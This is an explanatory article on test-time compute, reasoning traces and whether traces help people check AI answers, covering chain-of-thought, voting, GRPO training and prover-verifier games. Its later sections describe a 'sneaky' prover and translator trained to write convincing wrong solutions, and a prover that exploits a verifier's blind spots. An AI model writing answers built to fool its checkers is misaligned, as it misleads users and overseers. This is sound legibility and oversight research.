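# Test-time compute and reasoning traces as aids to checking AI answers

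## How models spend extra computation before they answer

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a particular question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Without changing the model, an operator can increase test-time compute by letting the model write more text before it answers, or by running it several times on the same question and comparing the results. Since late 2024, AI companies have also offered reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before each answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, may contain trial calculations, checks, abandoned approaches and notes on sources.

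Developers adopted these methods mainly because they raise accuracy. The methods also produce a large amount of written reasoning, which a person might use to check the answer. How useful the reasoning is for checking depends partly on how it is produced.

### Tokens and written steps

A language model writes text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the model runs the question and everything it has written so far through a fixed series of calculations, which gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the series again. Because the series has a fixed number of stages, each run, or pass, can only do a limited number of operations that depend on one another. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem within that limit. If it writes down intermediate results first, later passes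 can build on them.

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how much it can matter whether a model writes out its working before it answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. After an example that included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The team called this technique chain-of-thought prompting. A forerunner, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, was used mainly for work with programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

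The gain seems to depend on the steps containing something useful and coming before the answer, not on the extra tokens alone. Wei and colleagues had models replace the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, and accuracy stayed near that of a direct answer. (The dots were probably shorter than a full chain, so the comparison is not exact.) Accuracy was about the same when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K, a set of harder grade-school word problems.

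The benefit appeared only in models with about 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. The team also read 50 chains in which one large model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct and 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence.

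### Several attempts and a vote

Programs usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce a different chain each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this by sampling many chains and returning the most common final answer. Suppose a model writes five chains for the cafeteria problem. Three end at 9, one forgets the purchase and ends at 3, and one forgets the lunch and ends at 29. The program ignores the working, counts the answers and returns 9. In symbols, for final answers $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ it returns

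$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y],$$

the value $y$ that occurs most often.

If each chain has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five chains is right about 84% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even when most chains are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. With a 30% success rate and 40 chains, about 12 would give the right answer, and the other 28 would be spread across different wrong ones. But if half the chains misread the question in the same way, sampling more chains only makes that mistake more certain to win the vote.

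Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K by voting over 40 chains per question. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report a similar gain for another Google model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a harder set of mathematics problems, and add that the benefit levels off before 100 samples. This plateau would be expected if the most common answer to some questions is wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that it does not extend easily to open-ended writing.

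### Scorers, sources and revision

A program can also use a second model to score answers instead of counting them. Some scorers grade a complete solution. Others, known as process reward models, grade each step as it appears, which allows the program to search. In beam search, the program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those with the best scores. In Monte Carlo tree search, it builds a tree of partial solutions and returns most often to the branches that have scored well, while still trying some of the others. On the cafeteria problem, a good scorer would mark down a chain that began with 23 + 20 before the model had finished it. If the scorer were poor, the search would favour steps that only look right. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports a finding by Snell and colleagues that simple refinement may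 be enough for easy tasks, while complex ones increasingly require a search with a scorer.

None of this helps much when the model lacks a fact, so reasoning models can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and continue their chain once the result comes back. DeepSeek's developer documentation, *Thinking Mode*, gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model notes in its trace that it needs the date, calls a date tool, works out which day is tomorrow, calls a weather tool and then answers. For a system that searches the web, using more computation often means making more tool calls.

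Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, showed models statements from the reports of the UN's climate panel and asked how much confidence the panel's scientists had assigned to each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level for 48.7% of statements by reasoning alone and for 89.3% with search. The published reports print the confidence level next to each statement, so some of the gap may come from searches that found the printed level. Even so, the result illustrates that a source can supply information that longer reasoning cannot.

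A model can also revise a draft by criticising its own answer and then writing a new version. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) summarises several earlier studies as showing that, without outside feedback, such self-correction often fails to improve reasoning. A cruder method is to append the word "Wait" to a reasoning chain so that the model continues. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) credits this method to Muennighoff and colleagues.

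Researchers usually call a longer chain or a series of revisions sequential scaling, and independent samples parallel scaling. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) adds a hybrid category for methods that do both, such as tree search. Researchers still disagreed about which approach gives more accuracy for the same computation when *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviewed the question.

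### From prompting to trained reasoning

In 2022, a person supplied the worked examples and a separate program ran the votes. OpenAI changed this with o1, which it announced on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1's chain of thought by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. It published few details. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes o1 as trying alternatives within the chain of thought itself, without an explicit search algorithm.

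OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. Later models score much higher, but these results show that sampling and scoring can add to what a trained chain of thought achieves.

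In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, together with an account of its training. An experimental version, R1-Zero, shows the method in a simple form. For each training question, the model writes 16 outputs, as the Stanford slides record. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives, say, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then measures each output against its group:

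$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$ and sd is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right, the mean reward is 0.25, and each right output gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in outputs with positive values more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, no output stands out and the question contributes nothing.

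This training can produce backtracking without anyone writing examples of it. Some chains will by chance recheck a sum or drop a failing approach. On hard problems, these chains reach the right answer more often, so training makes such behaviour more common. The Stanford slides show accuracy and response length rising together during R1-Zero's training. Checking and starting over use tokens, which probably explains much of the growth in length.

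A reward of this kind depends only on the final answer. A muddled trace that ends at 9 earns as much as a clear one, and so does a trace in which two errors cancel out. The two chains that Wei and colleagues found to be right by coincidence would have received the full reward. Sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so training indirectly favours them, at least on problems where luck rarely works. It does not similarly favour text that a person can follow. Developers can add other rewards, but OpenAI chose not to train o1's chain to suit users' preferences because it wanted to be able to monitor the chain unaltered.

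### Settings for reasoning effort in late 2026

Most current reasoning models let the user choose how much work goes into an answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work at each effort level. The settings below come from that guide, Anthropic's *Effort*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, Kimi's *Use thinking models* and DeepSeek's documentation. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese models with downloadable weights.

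| Model | Effort levels | Default | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Vary by model, up to max | Varies by model | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | low, medium, high | medium | No such setting listed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Kimi) | low, high, max | max | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | low, high, max | high | Yes |

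Anthropic describes an effort level as a signal that influences behaviour. It doesn't set a fixed allowance, and Claude still reasons at low effort when a problem is hard enough. The level also affects more than the length of the trace. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a higher level leads the model to read more files, run more tests and double-check more of its work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at "high", and that "max" often adds only a small gain over "xhigh".

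### Trace, summary and written solution

Users of these systems may see three easily confused kinds of text. The raw trace is the text the model generates before its answer. The reasoning summary is a shortened, rewritten version of that trace. The written solution is the working included in the answer for the reader. DeepSeek and Kimi return the raw trace in a separate field, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold it and provide at most a summary.

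Another Anthropic developer page, *Thinking*, illustrates the difference with the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the model's reasoning gives the calculation in note form: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the divisor is 21. In one sample response, the answer then explains the method. In another, the answer is a single sentence stating that the divisor is 21. A reader who received that second response without requesting the summary would see none of the working the model had generated.

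At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary of the trace, and the reasoning model never receives it. The summary can therefore omit a mistake in the trace or introduce a new one. The reasoning model writes the solution, but as new text, which may present a neat derivation of a result that the trace reached by trial and error. Even the raw trace has limits as a record. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from the form users see, and treat neither as a faithful account of the model's internal computation.

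Extra computation does not necessarily show in the answer. Anthropic says the effort setting on Fable 5.2 barely changes the length of replies, and advises users to ask in the prompt if they want longer or shorter ones. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was teaching o1 to include useful ideas from its hidden chain of thought in its answers, to partly make up for not showing the chain.

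## What makes an answer checkable

An answer is checkable if a person or a program can reliably tell whether it is right. The checker must accept correct answers, a property known in the theory of interactive proofs as completeness, and reject wrong ones, which is known as soundness. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

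Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, state the two conditions formally. Let $x$ be a problem, $\pi(x)$ the solution that a model writes for it, and $v(x, z)$ the checker's verdict on any solution $z$, where 1 means full acceptance and 0 means rejection. Then

$$\text{Completeness: for every } x, \quad \pi(x) \text{ correct} \implies v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

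$$\text{Soundness: for every } x \text{ and } z, \quad z \text{ incorrect} \implies v(x, z) = 0$$

Completeness concerns only the solutions that this model writes, so a checker may require a particular layout as long as the model keeps to it. Soundness covers every wrong solution that anyone could write, including those designed to deceive. Kim and Lee adapted their definitions from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where the checker only has to reject wrong solutions from models of the same kind as the one that wrote the answer. Since neither people nor neural networks are perfect checkers, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues also measure how often the checker accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones written to fool it, instead of requiring it to judge every solution correctly.

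Both papers count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors therefore counts as correct, and a careful reader who rejects it lowers completeness.

Whether an answer is checkable depends on the checker's skill and available time. A mathematician with a free afternoon may be able to check a solution that a student with five minutes cannot. The student may judge steps by how familiar they look, and so reject a correct solution or accept a flawed one.

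### A factorisation, a proof, a diagnosis and a forecast

Suppose a model answers that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A reader can check this with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trial division would take up to 23 divisions, one for each prime number up to 83. The multiplication will reveal any wrong pair of factors. But if the model answers that a number is prime, the reader has no equally short calculation to check it.

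A long proof is checkable in principle, because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, but its length gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. If a reader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each valid step, the chance of getting through a valid 200-step proof without a false objection is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The reader can resolve each objection by thinking longer, but a tired reader who starts to skim will miss real errors.

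Medical judgements are even harder to check. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The physician finds out whether the disease was present only by ordering one, so a mistaken decision not to order it can look the same as a sound one. A second physician can check whether the first read the scan and the blood tests correctly, but may still weigh them differently.

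Even a perfect reader cannot tell whether a forecast is right when it is made. The reader can check the figures and arithmetic behind a 70% chance of rain, but even a dry day would not show that the forecast was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later repays while the other defaults. Examining their applications could not have shown which one would repay.

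Psychologists studying how groups solve problems drew a similar distinction. Fok and Weld recount that Laughlin and Adamopoulos placed tasks on a scale from "intellective" ones, which have a demonstrably correct answer, to "judgmental" ones, which do not. To solve a puzzle, a group often needs only one member with the right answer, as long as the others know enough to recognise it. A loan decision has no demonstrably correct answer, so the group has to settle for agreement.

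### The case for reasoning traces

The claim that a reasoning trace makes an answer easier to check depends on five premises:

1. The reader sees the steps.
2. The reader can follow them.
3. Errors in the answer show up as errors in the steps.
4. The reader looks for those errors.
5. Finding them costs less than solving the problem afresh.

Readers often do not see a model's reasoning steps, because several companies show at most a summary of the trace. A model may also do part of its reasoning within its forward passes, without including it in the trace.

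Readers may be unable to follow the steps they see because the trace is too long, uses private shorthand or assumes knowledge they lack. Fok and Weld point out that even a path drawn through a maze helps only those who know that a path may not cross a wall. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only to get the final answer right can make its solutions harder for people to judge.

Whether errors show up in the steps depends on the kind of reasoning. In a mathematical derivation, true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, so if the answer is wrong, a complete solution must contain an error. But every sentence in the reasoning behind a diagnosis can be true and reasonable even though the patient has something else. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". In their example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and correctly highlights the praise in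 its opening lines, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. An error can also be an omission, such as a condition in the question that the model never mentions.

A right answer with faulty steps also weakens the argument. A reader who spots the fault may wrongly reject the answer. A more careful reader will treat it as unproven but must then solve the problem from scratch, so the trace saves no time.

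Readers may not look for errors at all. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When the payment for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, the 114 participants accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions.

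The same team varied how hard the AI's suggestions were to check. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path to the exit. On grids of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On grids of 50 × 50, which were laborious to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same path were tedious to trace and did no better than a suggestion alone. In another condition, the path turned blue after passing through a wall, and the 15 participants accepted no wrong suggestions.

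These results support the idea that readers check an answer when checking takes little effort compared with solving. But the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a path that crossed a wall, so errors in the answer always showed up in the explanation. Errors in a language model's answers are not guaranteed to show up in its explanations.

### Checking without knowing how the answer arose

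Whether an answer is checkable depends on how the question, the answer and the steps on the page relate to one another, not on how the answer was found. The model that factorised 8,051 might have tried one prime after another, noticed that the number equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), copied the factors from a web page, or guessed. In each case, a reader can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

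Checkability is separate from faithfulness, which is whether a trace reports what led the model to its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe legible output as something a reader can verify while ignoring how the model reasoned. Kim and Lee build on this distinction by having a second model rewrite a finished solution in checkable form while keeping its answer, so the reader checks a text written after the first model settled on the answer.

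An explanation can help someone check an answer without being faithful to how the answer was reached, and it can also be faithful without helping anyone check. Fok and Weld mention people who solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards. The justification is unfaithful, but a listener can still use it to verify the answer. The full list of numerical weights in a large linear model is a faithful account of how it reached a prediction, but nobody could use it to tell whether the prediction is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) adds that people rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons, yet their explanations usually serve everyday purposes. It argues that text from a model can similarly help users evaluate an answer without describing the model's mechanism.

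Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot check the answer directly. Someone faced with a forecast or a contested diagnosis has to judge the source instead, and needs to know what the source relied on. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung. The highlight gives the physician good reason to doubt the diagnosis if the model used the mark, but no information about the diagnosis if the highlight is unfaithful.

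### Do explanations help only through verification?

By 2023, researchers had run many experiments in which an AI recommended a decision, sometimes with an explanation, and a person made the final choice. They hoped that the person and AI together would do better than either alone, a result called complementary performance, but explanations rarely produced it. To explain this, Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. On their account, describing the AI's reasoning helps only if it lets the person do this.

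They illustrate how much verification can achieve with a small calculation. Suppose an AI classifies images with only 10% accuracy, but its explanations let people recognise every correct classification. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those 10% and classify the rest unaided, reaching an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. The AI would be useless if people had no way to recognise its correct classifications.

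Fok and Weld's table of earlier work has 29 entries, each pairing a study with a task. In 21 entries, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and there was no complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did not do better than both people alone and AI alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and complementary performance occurred. In the remaining three, complementary performance occurred both with and without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. Most of the explanations were highlighted words or lists of influential factors, which differ a good deal from a modern reasoning trace.

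In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that deferring to it would not be the best strategy. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Few participants used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of their own accounts, only 2% of those answering the law-school questions described doing so.

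An explanation worked better in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). Over 500 participants decided whether to accept a system's answers to factual questions, such as who plays a character in a film. The system was right half the time. Participants who heard a Wikipedia sentence containing the answer were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who heard only a confidence score. This fits the theory, since a sentence from a trusted source can settle a factual question by itself. But these sentences also often misled people into accepting wrong answers. The researchers had also removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that didn't justify the answer, which probably made the passages look more useful than they would be in ordinary use.

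The best reply comes from Guo and colleagues, who argue that explanations can help without verifying anything. They may instead help people use information that is already in front of them. To make this precise, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the truth. Let $R_S$ be the average result this person achieves after seeing information $S$. If a program computes the explanation $Z$ entirely from the details of the case $X$ and the AI's prediction $\hat{Y}$, then the explanation contains nothing new, and

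$$R_{X, \hat{Y}, Z} = R_{X, \hat{Y}}.$$

An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from it. Real people can gain, because they overlook things or combine them badly. A trace might, for instance, remind a physician of a potassium reading on the third page of the notes. The reminder does not verify the diagnosis, but it can lead the physician to a better one. (A trace that reports the result of a web search falls outside the equation, since it may bring in facts that were not in the case.)

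Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments with this framework. For the reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that most explanations offered little information that participants had not already used, and the effects on accuracy were close to zero. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews in a study by Lai and Tan, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7.

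Random highlights cannot verify a recommendation, so this result counts against the claim that verification is the only way to improve decisions, but it does not show that the highlights helped people find the AI's mistakes. According to Bansal and colleagues, participants in that study were right about 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that made them defer to the AI more often would have raised their accuracy. Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can be useful without verifying the answer, but Fok and Weld's condition is still more relevant to a reader who wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

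### Persuading and informing

An explanation can persuade readers to accept more answers, right or wrong, or it can give them information that helps them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people could tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It distinguishes this ability, which it calls appropriate reliance, from trust and from willingness to follow advice. Someone who always follows an accurate AI may still be unable to recognise its mistakes.

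In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. Without a trace, a reader accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A persuasive trace raises both rates, to 90% and 70%. An informative trace also raises acceptance of right answers to 90%, but it lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 20%, so the reader accepts two wrong answers instead of the seven accepted with the persuasive trace.

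| What the reader does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without a trace | 63 | 4 | 6.0% | 69 |
| Judges with a persuasive trace | 81 | 7 | 8.0% | 84 |
| Judges with an informative trace | 81 | 2 | 2.4% | 89 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 10.0% | 90 |

With the persuasive trace, the reader gives more correct verdicts than before, 84 instead of 69, because most answers were right to begin with. Yet the answers that the reader goes on to use contain a larger share of errors. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right and the reader accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of errors among accepted answers is

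$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

For a given model, this depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$, which is 0.57 without a trace, 0.78 with the persuasive trace and 0.22 with the informative trace.

Checking can be worthwhile even though accepting everything gives the most correct verdicts, because a reader who rejects an answer can look for another. With either trace, the reader accepts 81 right answers and must find more than 9 others to do better than accepting everything. The informed reader has 17 rejected questions on which to find them, and the persuaded reader has only 12. If the reader cannot solve the rejected questions by other means, accepting everything may be better, unless a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

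Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, designed a measure that raters cannot inflate by accepting every answer. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the justification. They then show the justification, calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the four shares. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

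The team applied this measure to seven models on mathematical and factual questions, using other language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors are hard for anyone to spot, and sorting the answers by difficulty probably removes only some of this effect. However, a similar decline occurred during the training of a single small model, Tulu 3.1. Without a justification, raters missed some of its wrong answers to grade-school problems. With the justification, they caught 72% of those before the model's developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and 60% afterwards.

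Rewriting the justifications to add information raised scores more consistently than rewriting them in a clearer style, which did not reliably help. For mathematics, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared the solution with alternative attempts and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

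## Whether people can follow the steps, and training models to make them clear

In experiments with grade-school word problems, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions harder to judge. They also developed a training method that keeps solutions clear but loses some accuracy. Other researchers have since tried to avoid that loss, or have measured how readable the traces of newer reasoning models are.

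### Rewarding only the right answer

The OpenAI team started with a GPT-4-family model that it had lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. It then used reinforcement learning, with a program that rewarded a solution only if the final answer was right. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

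To measure the effect on readers, the team asked 75 contractors to judge solutions written before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Half of the solutions they saw had correct final answers. The team left out problems that a model got correct in all 128 attempts or in none, and excluded four contractors whose verdicts looked like guesses. It collected 15,983 judgements, including some on solutions from the clearer method described below.

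Contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones before the reinforcement learning, but afterwards they were slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reader has most reason to check.

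The time limit probably explains some of this, since contractors who could not finish a long solution had to guess. The scoring may also have contributed, because contractors who rejected a muddled solution with the right answer were probably marked wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the solutions became harder to judge quickly, but weaker evidence about how well a reader with more time could judge them.

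### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions clear, Kirchner and colleagues had a strong model (the prover) write for a much weaker one (the verifier), which stood in for a human reader. When they rewarded the prover simply for solutions that the verifier accepted, it learned to exploit the verifier's blind spots, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20% in the early rounds.

They therefore adapted a game devised by Anil and colleagues, in which the verifier also trains on solutions written to deceive it. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do so. Each round has two phases:

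1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, on a separate set of problems. Half of the time it plays the helpful role and half of the time the sneaky one.

The team then adds the new solutions to the verifier's training data, resets both models to their original weights, and starts the next round. The verifier now trains on the tricks that fooled it in earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

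The prover's reward depends on both the final answer and the verifier's score. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and a program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score to get $V'$. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

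where a right solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to the cafeteria problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the values of $V'$ are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the top-scoring solution ends at 29 and the other three end at the right answer, 9, the rewards are −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. Two of the right solutions lose points because the verifier found them less convincing than average. This is how the reward favours clarity as well as correctness.

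The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right answer is 45. In OpenAI's published example from round 1, the sneaky prover correctly makes Shawna 9 and then writes that 5 × 9 = 36. In an example from round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

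Verifiers also became harder to fool. The team trained separate attackers whose only task was to fool them. After the first round, no attacker could fool a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute within the 8,000 steps allowed. Until round 4, some could still fool a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

### Why the verifier's size mattered

Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and gave 385 dollars as the amount he had paid. With equal compute, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

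Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to judge the solutions at all, so its scores would give the prover no useful guidance. When the two models are alike, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. An equally strong verifier may also be able to follow steps that a person cannot, which would weaken the pressure on the prover to write clearly. The team could not rule out that training would have worked in both cases with better settings.

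The details of the reward mattered too. In one variant, any solution that did not fit its role received a fixed penalty, however convincing it was. The helpful and sneaky solutions then became so different in style that even a very small model could tell them apart. The verifier could probably do well by recognising the style, without learning to spot errors.

### The legibility tax

Over the rounds of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before reinforcement learning, and more of them were correct. But according to OpenAI, the helpful prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained only to get right answers. Kim and Lee put the two provers' accuracy at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

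Its size depends partly on when training stops. A developer could stop the accuracy-only training early and get a less accurate model whose solutions are easier to read, but the team knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. The experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

The evidence on whether the sneaky solutions fooled people is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and became less accurate in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The main study tested people on the helpful prover's mistakes, not on solutions designed to deceive, so it does not show whether the verifier's gain in soundness carries over to human readers.

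### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that training for clear solutions had reduced accuracy more than necessary, because the prover had to use the same written steps to work out the answer and to get a high score from the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to make its steps clear, and training another to turn the result into a clear solution.

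Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They trained a solver only for right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's solution, and learned to write a version of that solution that a small verifier would accept. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator were based on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

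| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is harder to interpret, because the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the translator could work from a finished draft. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured during training, but did not test whether people could check them more easily.

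The method does not correct a wrong first answer. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to keep those answers too. Kim and Lee's proof assumes an ideal verifier, which rejects every such translation, so the user would know that the answer was wrong but would still not have the right one. Real verifiers and readers make mistakes, and when the solver is wrong, the translator in the proof has to make a wrong answer convincing, just as a sneaky one does.

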